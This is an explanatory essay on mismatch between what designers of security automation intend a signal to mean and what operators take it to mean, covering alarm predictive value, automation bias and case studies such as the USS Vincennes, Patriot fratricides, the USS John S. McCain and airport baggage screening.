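# Designer and End-User Mismatch in National Security AI Systems

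## Builders, users and the signals between them

Designer and end-user mismatch is a difference between what a system's output means, given how the system works, and what the user thinks it means. It is a common hazard in national security because armies, border agencies, police forces and airports mostly use systems that others built. The engineers rarely meet the users, who act on what appears on a screen.

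In an invented case, an officer at an airport checkpoint is watching bags pass through a scanner when a red box appears on her screen around a dark shape beside a laptop. The screen shows no number or words, and she has perhaps ten seconds before the queue backs up. The box could mean that the scanner has found a weapon, or only that the shape is unclear and a person should look. After a week of boxes around phone chargers, she may think it means little. To the engineers, the box means only that the software scored that part of the image above 0.3 for resemblance to the weapons in its training images. The airport's managers chose that threshold so that few weapons would get past, knowing that most boxes would surround harmless things.

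### The parties and what each of them knows

The builder is the company or agency that designs and programs the system. Its designers know which images they trained the software on, how it computes a score and where it did badly in testing, but they usually know little about how the officer's shift runs. An integrator fits the builder's software into the scanners, networks and procedures of the place where people will use it. The integrator may be the first to notice that the airport's older scanners produce grainier images than those in the builder's tests, and may decide whether the score appears beside the box or stays hidden.

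The airport authority is the fielding organisation, which puts the system into use and sets the rules for using it. It knows what closing a terminal costs and what the police have warned about, but seldom knows how the system produces a score. The end user is the officer, who can see how the traveller is behaving and remembers how last week's boxes turned out. The decision affects the traveller, who knows what the dark shape is but has not yet been asked. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a military laboratory builds and installs a system, but the knowledge usually stays divided among its departments.

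Integrators get the least attention. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) studies AI systems that would advise leaders on whether to go to war, and places integrators in a "sandwich position" between developers and users who may understand little of each other's work. When such a system fails, people tend to blame the design or the user, and nobody examines the integration. The paper uses Japanese naval cryptography as a historical example. Builders often judge cryptographic tools secure because of the mathematics, and users can take that judgement as permission to transmit freely. In 1943 the Japanese transmitted the full escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight, and the Americans decrypted it and shot him down. The example shows that users can understand "secure" more loosely than builders do, although the code also had a technical weakness, since the enemy could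 read it.

### Norman's three models

The standard account of how meaning gets from designer to user comes from Donald Norman, a psychologist who writes on design. In *User Centered System Design*, a 1986 book with Stephen Draper, he distinguished the designer's model, which is the designer's understanding of how the product works, from the user's model, which is the understanding the user forms. Between them is the system image, which consists of the product as the user meets it and any manuals and help that come with it. Norman repeats in *Design as Communication* (2004) that the designer can communicate with the user only through the system image. If the screen shows a red box and the manual is in a supervisor's drawer, the engineers have told the officer little beyond the red box.

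Norman calls human beings "explanation machines" because, when they don't know why a device did something, they fill the gap with a story that is apt to be wrong. In one of his examples, a greyed-out menu command shows the user that the command is unavailable, but not why or how to make it available again. Similarly, an alarm's red box marks a place without giving a reason. People fill in some of the rest from context. A wire tray in a shower is obviously for soap, but the same tray elsewhere would puzzle anyone. The officer's context is her working life, in which red means danger, while the designer may have picked red because it stood out against the colours of an X-ray image.

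Norman also considers people designers when they choose ready-made products and arrange them in a room. On that view, the integrator and the fielding organisation are designing whenever they hide a score or move an alarm to another screen.

James Landay's 2012 lecture *conceptual models* calls this failure "conceptual model mismatch" and lists errors and slow performance among its effects. The software researcher Daniel Jackson, in an essay also titled *conceptual models*, objects that Norman takes the underlying mechanism largely for granted and works on the interface that presents it. This limit matters a good deal for security systems. If a scanner boxes every dense object, no choice of colour or wording will make the box informative, and somebody has to change the scanner. Norman's scheme also makes the designer's model the standard that the user's model should match, but designers can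 be wrong about their own systems. A definition of mismatch should therefore compare the user's understanding with the system itself.

### What counts as a mismatch

A signal is anything about a system from which a user draws a conclusion. Examples include the red box, a percentage, a status light and a sentence in a computer-written summary. A screen with no box is also a signal, because the officer draws a conclusion from it. A signal's meaning depends on the conditions under which the system produces it, and on how often those conditions coincide with a real threat where the system is used. A mismatch is a difference between that meaning and what the end user takes the signal to mean.

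Defined this way, mismatch concerns interpretation and can exist when nothing bad happens. An officer who reads every box as "weapon found" misunderstands the box even when she opens the bag and finds a knife. She can also read the box correctly, weigh the odds sensibly and still let a dangerous bag through.

In a malfunction, the system breaks its specification. A timing fault, for example, might make the scanner draw the box on the wrong bag. A mismatch can occur even when the system works as specified. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a textbook on system safety, argues that highly reliable software can meet its specification and still be unsafe, because the specification left something out or demanded the wrong thing. In one of her cases, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the software requirements did not mention that the sensors in the landing legs might generate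 false readings, so software that met the requirements could still respond to them. An investigator who checks only whether a scanner met its specification may well pass one that misleads everyone who uses it.

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. The user understands the signal but does the wrong thing, as when the officer knows that the box calls for a search but presses "clear" out of habit. Explaining the box to her again would not help, but moving the button might. The line between slips and mismatch is blurred for "mode errors", which Norman counts as slips. In a mode error, the user misjudges what state the system is in and does what would have been right in the other state. In Norman's example, a user of an experimental text editor tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode and destroyed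 the whole manuscript. If the user mistook the mode because of what the display showed or failed to show, the user misread a signal, and the error belongs with mismatch.

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute's journal, warn that modern image classifiers are vulnerable to "adversarial examples", situations that an opponent designs to confuse the software. A smuggler might pack a knife so that its score stays under 0.3 and the screen stays empty. The scanner is then working as specified, and the officer may understand that an empty screen means only a low score. There is still a mismatch if she believes that an empty screen is reliable against someone who is trying to beat the scanner.

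### Thresholds, error rates and predictive value

The 0.3 in the invented case is a threshold, the score above which a system raises an alarm or reports a match. Lowering the threshold makes the scanner catch more weapons but also flag more chargers, and raising it does the opposite. The hit rate is the share of real threats that trigger the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Builders can measure both rates on test bags, and the rates should stay fairly similar elsewhere if the bags and scanners resemble those in the test.

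The officer needs to know how likely it is that this particular box surrounds a weapon. That probability, called the predictive value of the alarm, depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among the bags screened. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give an airport example in which the hit rate is 95 percent, the false alarm rate is 5 percent and one bag in a hundred holds a threat. Only about 16 percent of the alarms are then correct, because harmless bags are so much more common than threats. A builder could truthfully advertise this scanner as "95 percent accurate", but an officer who took that figure as the chance that a boxed bag is dangerous would overestimate the danger by a factor of about six.

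Which of these numbers people receive affects how well they use a detector. Du and colleagues had 60 university students keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while an imperfect detector flagged possible threats in the drones' photographs. Some participants learned the detector's predictive values, some its overall share of correct outputs, and some its hit rate and the share of harmless cases it correctly left unflagged. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately than the others and scored lower. Students in a drone simulation are very different from officers at a checkpoint, but both would have to do the same calculation in their heads.

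Users may work out an alarm's rough predictive value without help. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suppose that operators learn from experience how often an alarm is right, but not the technical rates behind it. The designer and the user can therefore have quite different figures for the same machine, and both can be correct. The absence of an alarm also has a predictive value, which is the probability that there is then no threat. As threats become rarer, this value tends to rise while the alarm's falls, so an officer may have good reason to doubt most alarms but trust most screens without one.

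### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out the terms that most later work has used to describe how people act on signals from automation. "Misuse" is over-reliance on automation, which they linked to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation or using it too little. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the people who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses had ignored the base rate. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people left to run it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

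Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, or relying on it more than anyone intended. Researchers now mostly call this automation bias. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a system's output when it is right. The same workforce can show both. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

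Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In their examples, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. This requires more than the right average level of trust. Trust also needs what Lee and See call specificity. If the scanner is good at detecting guns and poor at detecting blades, an officer with one general opinion of it will trust it too little on guns and too much on blades.

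Mismatch is one of several causes of bad reliance. Lee and See stress that how people use a machine also depends on their workload and self-confidence, not only on what they believe about it. An officer may correctly understand that nearly all the boxes are false alarms and still search every bag because her supervisor counts the searches.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the harm from over-reliance into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They also describe a case that involved both malfunction and over-reliance. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters,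 because people found mass theft by branch managers easier to believe than a computer error.

### Why security work hides mismatch

Security organisations rarely get the quick correction that a shop gets from customers when its till overcharges them. An officer can work for years without a real bomb passing through her scanner, and nobody opens the bags she clears to check them, so she learns a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses. Müller and colleagues make the same point about the gravest decisions. A failure of cryptography can come to light because the enemy acts on the messages it reads, but if a government launches a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's interpretation of troop movements, nobody can observe what those troops would otherwise have done.

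Secrecy removes some of the remaining ways to correct a mismatch. The organisation fielding the system may have good reason to keep its thresholds from its own officers, who could leak them to smugglers. The builder may lack the clearance to see real images or to learn how alarms were resolved. Each restriction can be sensible by itself, but together they can leave nobody able to compare what the box means with what officers think it means.

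Kahn and colleagues list time limits, workload and stress among the conditions that can worsen over-reliance, though they note that these can also reduce it. Jatho and Kroll imagine a gunner whose targeting aid scored 98 percent on a test where trained people scored 88. They ask whether anyone will question its output when missiles are in the air. The score is an average over the test scenes, so the aid could still be wrong about the vehicle now in the sights. Practice might teach the gunner when to doubt it, but people who no longer do a task unaided lose the skill they would need to catch the machine's mistakes. Staff turnover has a similar effect on the whole organisation. An officer who has learned over two years which of the system's red boxes deserve a second look takes that knowledge to her next post, and her successor has to learn it again.

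### When the designers do not know either

The builders of a learned model only partly know what its signal means. They choose the training examples and the training method, but training produces the rule, as a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. The builders can report how often a high score coincided with a weapon in their tests, but they generally cannot say which features of the dark shape beside the laptop produced the score.

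Some of this predates machine learning. Leveson had already observed that it is easy to build ordinary software whose behaviour nobody can predict under all conditions. Learned models make this difficulty routine. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that no reviewer can answer this conclusively for a system whose behaviour cannot be predicted.

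Jatho and Kroll explain that a model given a scene that fits no pattern it has learned still produces an output, which can look just like a well-founded one. They therefore dislike the word "recognition", because it suggests that the software understands what it has picked out. If the dark shape is a kind of object that appears nowhere in the training images, the box around it still looks like every other box. The engineer can then say little more about it than the officer can, and even a careful manual would give the officer only the builder's guess.

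## Status displays in weapons and warships

A status signal describes the machine itself, unlike the red box at the checkpoint, which is about a bag. The signal shows what the machine is doing, which mode it is in, who controls it or which object it is tracking. It can be a lamp, a label beside a dot on a radar screen or a row of numbers. Most people know that an alarm can be false, but a status signal looks like a plain fact, so a user who misreads one has little reason to check.

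Mode confusion, in which a user acts as if the system were in another mode, destroyed the manuscript in Norman's example. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes a graver case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When the airspeed indicators froze, the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots in full control. The automation would have overridden a dangerous input in the normal flight mode, but it allowed any input in the emergency mode, which the pilots had experienced only in simulators. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. Investigators could not explain why he kept pulling, so mode confusion is only a plausible explanation for the crash.

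Misjudging an alarm is mostly an error about probability. An officer who thinks that half the boxes surround weapons would judge them better if told the correct proportion. Mode confusion is instead a mistake about whether the system is in automatic, which is not a matter of probability. An order that is safe in one mode can kill someone in the other. A crew can also read a value correctly but attach it to the wrong object, as happened at least once on the USS *Vincennes*.

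### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. It flew inside its assigned air corridor, straight towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

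The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system built by the American company RCA that joins radar, computers and missiles. Its computers recorded data on tape, so investigators could compare it with the crew's reports. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) established that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile struck.

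Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller readout at each console, and only for the track the operator had selected. Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one.

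The trouble began when the crew tried to identify the aircraft. Warships interrogate an aircraft by radio, and its transponder replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, but any aircraft can reply in Mode III. The airliner sent the same Mode III code throughout its flight. But the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code on a separate control box, and American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters.

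The box collected replies from one patch of the map, called a range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airport. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. If so, the display meant that something near Bandar Abbas was sending a military code, but the operator thought the airliner was sending it. The main Aegis computers never linked the code to the airliner.

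A crew member announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and a colleague attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. From then on, Captain Rogers could see the crew member's guess beside symbols that came from the radar. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The screen also showed the air corridor, which was 20 nautical miles wide, as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, since other airliners had kept to the middle. Fogarty does not attribute this suspicion to the line, but a viewer cannot tell from a single line that an aircraft is well inside its corridor.

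The altitudes reported to Rogers over the internal circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track data to the senior officers, began to report that the airliner was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The table compares the altitudes on the tape with those that crew members broadcast at the time or later recalled.

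| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the Aegis tape (feet) | Altitude according to the crew (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | 7,000, in a radio warning to the aircraft |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 by one account, 7,700 by another |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling by one account, 7,800 by another |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 to 7,800 |

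Some of these memories were probably of accurate readings that people remembered as coming from the wrong moment. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist whether the pressure of the fight had affected what the crew perceived, and on their advice he concluded that stress may have played a major role. The coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and he seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, an error the report calls "scenario fulfillment". His behaviour is consistent with this explanation, since he used every gap on the circuit to repeat his warnings and was reportedly yelling towards the end. But the theory could explain almost any false report, and the tape cannot confirm it.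 Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, notes that later examinations attributed the crew's mistakes to information overload and unwieldy displays.

Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude on his readout, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, and it came a mile closer roughly every ten seconds. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" on a crowded circuit could well have thought the airliner was diving.

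Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, said he argued at length with his boss in the 1970s for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Ding explains that without such an indicator, operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper, which helps explain why nobody corrected the coordinator. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that a quick look at the readout would have shown the captain's air-warfare adviser that the altitude was increasing. But the readout would have shown only one number, and the adviser also had to remember an earlier one to see a climb. Still, a reading above 12,000 feet should have made him doubt that the aircraft was in a steep dive. He told investigators that he did not check, because he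 trusted the people making the reports.

The last explanation is that a sailor on the *Vincennes* looked up the airliner under an outdated track number. Ships use these numbers to share data about an aircraft. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* entered the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis may then have adopted that number automatically. Soon afterwards 4474 belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who looked up 4474 would have received correct data, but for a distant aircraft that was descending. Ding takes this reconstruction from Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway and argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when a number changed.

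Fogarty reported that no such "crossover" occurred, reasoning that two aircraft never carried the number 4131 at the same time. That does not rule out confusion over the old number, and his own timeline partly supports Dotterway. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then flying at about 360 knots. Two of the crew later recalled its speed as 445 or 450 knots, which fits the other aircraft much better. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet during those five seconds, so the tape does not show that anyone saw it low or descending.

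These explanations are compatible, and the surviving data do not show how much each contributed. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their own consoles. The missing indicator is perhaps the most useful explanation to know about, because without it the crew would have had a poor chance of catching the false report, whatever its cause.

Officials disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since the aircraft was closing on the ship, had come from an airfield that fighters used and did not answer warnings. The captain of the *Sides* saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he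 was not in the gun battle.

The misreading also persisted after the engagement, when the *Vincennes* reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Crowe first said it was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

When some of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had functioned as designed, but he also found no negligence by any crew member. Ding points out that the official report never mentions RCA. Yet Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the range gate follow the selected track. Crowe added that the Navy should examine a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These are sensible remedies for a display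 that misleads its users, and they seem inconsistent with the praise for the system's performance.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's air-defence missile system, built mainly by Raytheon. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

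Ding counts these three incidents among 12 Patriot engagements in the war, while Breaking Defense counts 11 launches, of which two hit friendly aircraft. The figures would agree if the twelfth engagement were the F-16 incident, in which the Americans fired at the battery. The error rate was very high on either count.

A Patriot crew sees how the computer has classified an approaching object and whether the system has identified it as friendly. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. A missing friendly reply was therefore weak evidence of an enemy. The computer could also mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and lead the crew to believe that a missile was flying at its own battery. Ding,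 who draws on both inquiries and on Paul Scharre's work on autonomous weapons, reports that operational tests had exposed this risk, but nobody had corrected it or covered it in the operators' training.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado incident found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Breaking Defense, however, reports that batteries were then in automatic mode, in which the system fires at a threat unless a person stops it. In that mode, the crew would have had that minute to decide whether to intervene, and people under pressure could easily lose sight of the fact that doing nothing would let the system fire.

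Breaking Defense also reports that much of Patriot's automatic software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and a miss could have killed millions, so it made sense to lean towards firing. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft. In the terms of the checkpoint example, it kept the old bias after the base rate had changed. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying Patriot, neither the Army's leaders nor the operators understood this.

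In the F-16 incident, the pilot, rather than the Patriot crew, read the signal. It was a radar lock, which shows that a radar is following an aircraft, and he responded as he would have to an enemy. He had some reason for concern, since Patriot radars, Ding reports, locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near the radars.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a clear example of mode confusion. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army tried to put people back in charge of firing. According to Breaking Defense, the computers stayed in automatic mode to keep tracking threats, but the crews put the launchers on standby. Then the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, which operators called a "ghost track".

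The battalion's tactical director ordered, "bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare to fire. When they obeyed, the launchers reconnected to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and fired. The order would have been a sensible precaution if the computer had been in manual mode. The safeguard had left the launchers and the computer in different states, and "ready" referred only to the launchers.

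Accounts of the Patriot incidents disagree mainly about what would have prevented them. The Defense Science Board task force wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classifications. He is probably right about the Tornado if the crew had no better evidence than the faulty identification. The argument is weaker for the F/A-18, because someone who knew what "ready" did could have given a different order without knowing more about the aircraft.

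An Army study set out to examine the operators' vigilance, but it ended by warning against blaming them too much and pointed to problems in how the system was developed. Vigilance was still a reasonable place to start. Major General Michael Vane, quoted in Breaking Defense, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic."

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and hit an oil tanker, the *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died. According to Ding, the crew was confused about who was controlling the destroyer.

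The crew controlled the destroyer's steering and engines through a computerised bridge system built by Northrop Grumman. About an hour before the collision, the commanding officer, Alfredo Sanchez, switched the system to backup mode. He was used to running it that way, partly because he had been unable to understand some of its automated functions during sea trials. Despite its name, backup mode removed built-in safeguards, and it let crew members at different stations around the ship take over the steering.

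Each of the two propellers had its own thrust control, which the crew could move from one station to another. In the minutes before the collision, they became unsure which station controlled which propeller. A ship turns when one propeller drives harder than the other, so a sailor who thinks he is slowing the whole ship may be turning it. A change of control can also look like a breakdown, because if steering has passed to another station, the helmsman turns his wheel and the ship doesn't respond. The display needs to show him whether steering has moved or failed.

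The steering controls on the *McCain* were on touch screens, which convey everything visually, whereas an operator can feel the position of a mechanical throttle. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault notices, which builders mean as prompts to act, because the displays were hard to interpret.

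The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and at first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the operators' errors more likely and that the people on watch were acutely fatigued. Other investigations found that they had too little training on the system. Even the Navy's own review, unlike the 1988 report, criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment.

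Ding goes further and traces the collision mainly to how the Navy bought the system. He chose his cases to test that theory, and fatigue and poor training are serious alternative explanations. Sanchez chose the backup mode himself, partly because he found the builder's normal mode unclear, so it is hard to blame only the crew or only the design.

### From programmed modes to learned behaviour

None of these accidents involved machine learning. Ding argues that their lessons still apply because military AI will also reach its users as software, and he thinks attention to novel risks has obscured some familiar ones. Unclear modes and split control can occur with or without a neural network. A drone with a learned image classifier can have its launcher on standby while its computer is in automatic, as Patriot did.

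The problem of who is in control also carries over, as experience with Tesla's Autopilot suggests. Autopilot assists with driving but requires the driver to keep watching. In 2016 a car on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it and drove into it, killing the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot was on, so it would steer and brake in response to what it detected, but a driver could easily assume that it would handle the road without supervision. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Tesla's then president admitted that he had grown so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed exits while busy with emails or calls. He was well placed to know what the feature could do, so ignorance is unlikely to explain his inattention.

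As with the Navy, the official emphasis moved from the user towards the design. Breaking Defense reports that the US road safety regulator at first held Tesla blameless. After examining nearly a thousand crashes, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role, and it concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and made the visual alerts more prominent through a software update. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with written notes but no training, and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. A missile crew could face the same difficulty if an update changed what a familiar indicator meant between one watch and the next.

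Mode displays work less well for learned models. Designers can list the modes of conventional software, and a good display can show which one is active. A learned model can become much less accurate on unfamiliar images without changing mode, so an indicator that correctly reads "automatic, no faults" does not alert the crew to the loss of accuracy. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to do something, they hand control back to a person who may have no chance of success. A learned system may not even hand back control, because it first has to detect that it cannot handle the situation.

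Better displays might also help less if a learned classifier identified the aircraft. On the *Vincennes* the correct altitude was in the computer, and the Navy could have put it on the large screen. But Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe stressed in his endorsement of Fogarty's report, and a sailor supplied the label "F-14". If a classifier had supplied it, the system might have held no correct identification for a better display to show. The label could also have appeared without anyone announcing it, in which case the officer who jumped up to suggest a commercial aircraft would have had no colleague's claim to dispute.

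## Alarms in transport security and policing

A better display can help less with checkpoint alarms than with the altitude on the *Vincennes*. The ship's computer had the correct altitude, whereas an alarm system has only a score that has crossed a threshold. In a baggage scanner, the score might measure how closely the material in a bag resembles an explosive. In software that monitors a school's cameras, it might measure how closely an object resembles a gun.

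### From error rates to the chance of a weapon

This formula gives an alarm's predictive value, the chance that it is right:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real threats and trigger the alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but still trigger it.

Suppose 1,000,000 passengers walk through an airport's scanners and 10 of them carry a weapon. The scanners have a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. They flag 9 of the 10 armed passengers, but they also flag 5 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 50,000 people. Only about 1 alarm in 5,600 identifies an armed passenger. An officer who dealt with 20 alarms a day would find a weapon less than once a year.

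A higher hit rate would hardly help her. Even if the scanners caught all ten weapons, only about 1 alarm in 5,000 would be for a real weapon. The false alarm rate matters far more, because harmless passengers set off nearly all the alarms. Cutting that rate to 0.5 percent would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 560 would be for a real weapon. The same arithmetic applies to face recognition at checkpoints.

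### Who chooses the threshold

Raising the threshold might cut the 50,000 false alarms to 5,000 but let four of the ten weapons through instead of one. Engineers cannot settle on technical grounds whether that is an improvement, because it depends on how bad a missed weapon is compared with thousands of needless searches.

The trade-off exists because harmless and dangerous items can produce similar scores. When the scores are well separated, a higher threshold can reduce false alarms without missing any threats. In a small laboratory test of devices that detect traces of explosives, *Application of Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves for Explosives Detection* found that a higher threshold would have removed one device's false alarms without losing any detections. The scores of harmless and dangerous passenger bags are much less clearly separated.

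Several parties share the choice between missing fewer threats and raising fewer false alarms. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems* explains that European Union law sets minimum performance requirements for explosives detection equipment. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell airports a scanner that raises few alarms because it misses too many explosives. Designers usually favour catching more threats anyway. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, scanners that met one European standard caught 80 to 90 percent of explosives but also flagged about 20 percent of harmless bags.

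The fielding organisation then decides what happens after an alarm. In most countries, a flagged bag goes to a second officer, who searches it. Some countries let the screener examine the X-ray image first and clear the bag if she thinks the alarm is false, because searching a fifth of all bags would hold up the queue. Detection then depends on her judgement as well as on the threshold that the regulator and the builder chose. If the scanner flags 86 percent of bags containing explosives and she clears half of them, only 43 percent are caught, plus any she finds without its help.

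### False alarms and rare targets

People who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The rarity of threats has a similar effect even without an alarm. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become more inclined to judge that a bag is safe.

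Many airports project stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto the images of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent. Screeners also learn whether they caught the projected item, which gives them some of the feedback on misses that they almost never get from real bags.

Even with these projections, most alarms would be false. CASRA puts the share of images with real or simulated explosives at 1 to 2 percent. With a hit rate of 86 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the formula gives a predictive value of 4 to 8 percent, and nearly all of the correct alarms would be for simulated bombs.

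### Experiments with professional screeners

The most direct evidence on how screeners treat such alarms comes from a Swiss group that includes David Hügli (also spelled Huegli) and Adrian Schwaninger. In three experiments, working screeners judged X-ray images on a simulator that drew red frames around possible explosives.

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners with three simulated detection systems. One resembled the scanners then in use, one raised fewer alarms, and one imitated a scanner that the airport switches on for only a quarter of bags. The table gives the figures from CASRA.

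| Simulated system | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like scanners in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed the alarms about as often as the alarms were right. This apparent calibration helps only if screeners follow the right alarms. With the system that resembled existing scanners, they ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives (those without wires or a detonator). They did distinguish true alarms from false ones with some success, following true alarms more often and clearing most of the false ones.

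The type of threat explains much of this. A complete bomb has a power source, a detonator and wires, which trained screeners can recognise. They found 79 to 88 percent of the complete bombs with every system, even the one that flagged only 21 percent. A bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. The scanner responds to the material, but the screener judges mostly by appearance, so she may learn very little from a second look at the framed area.

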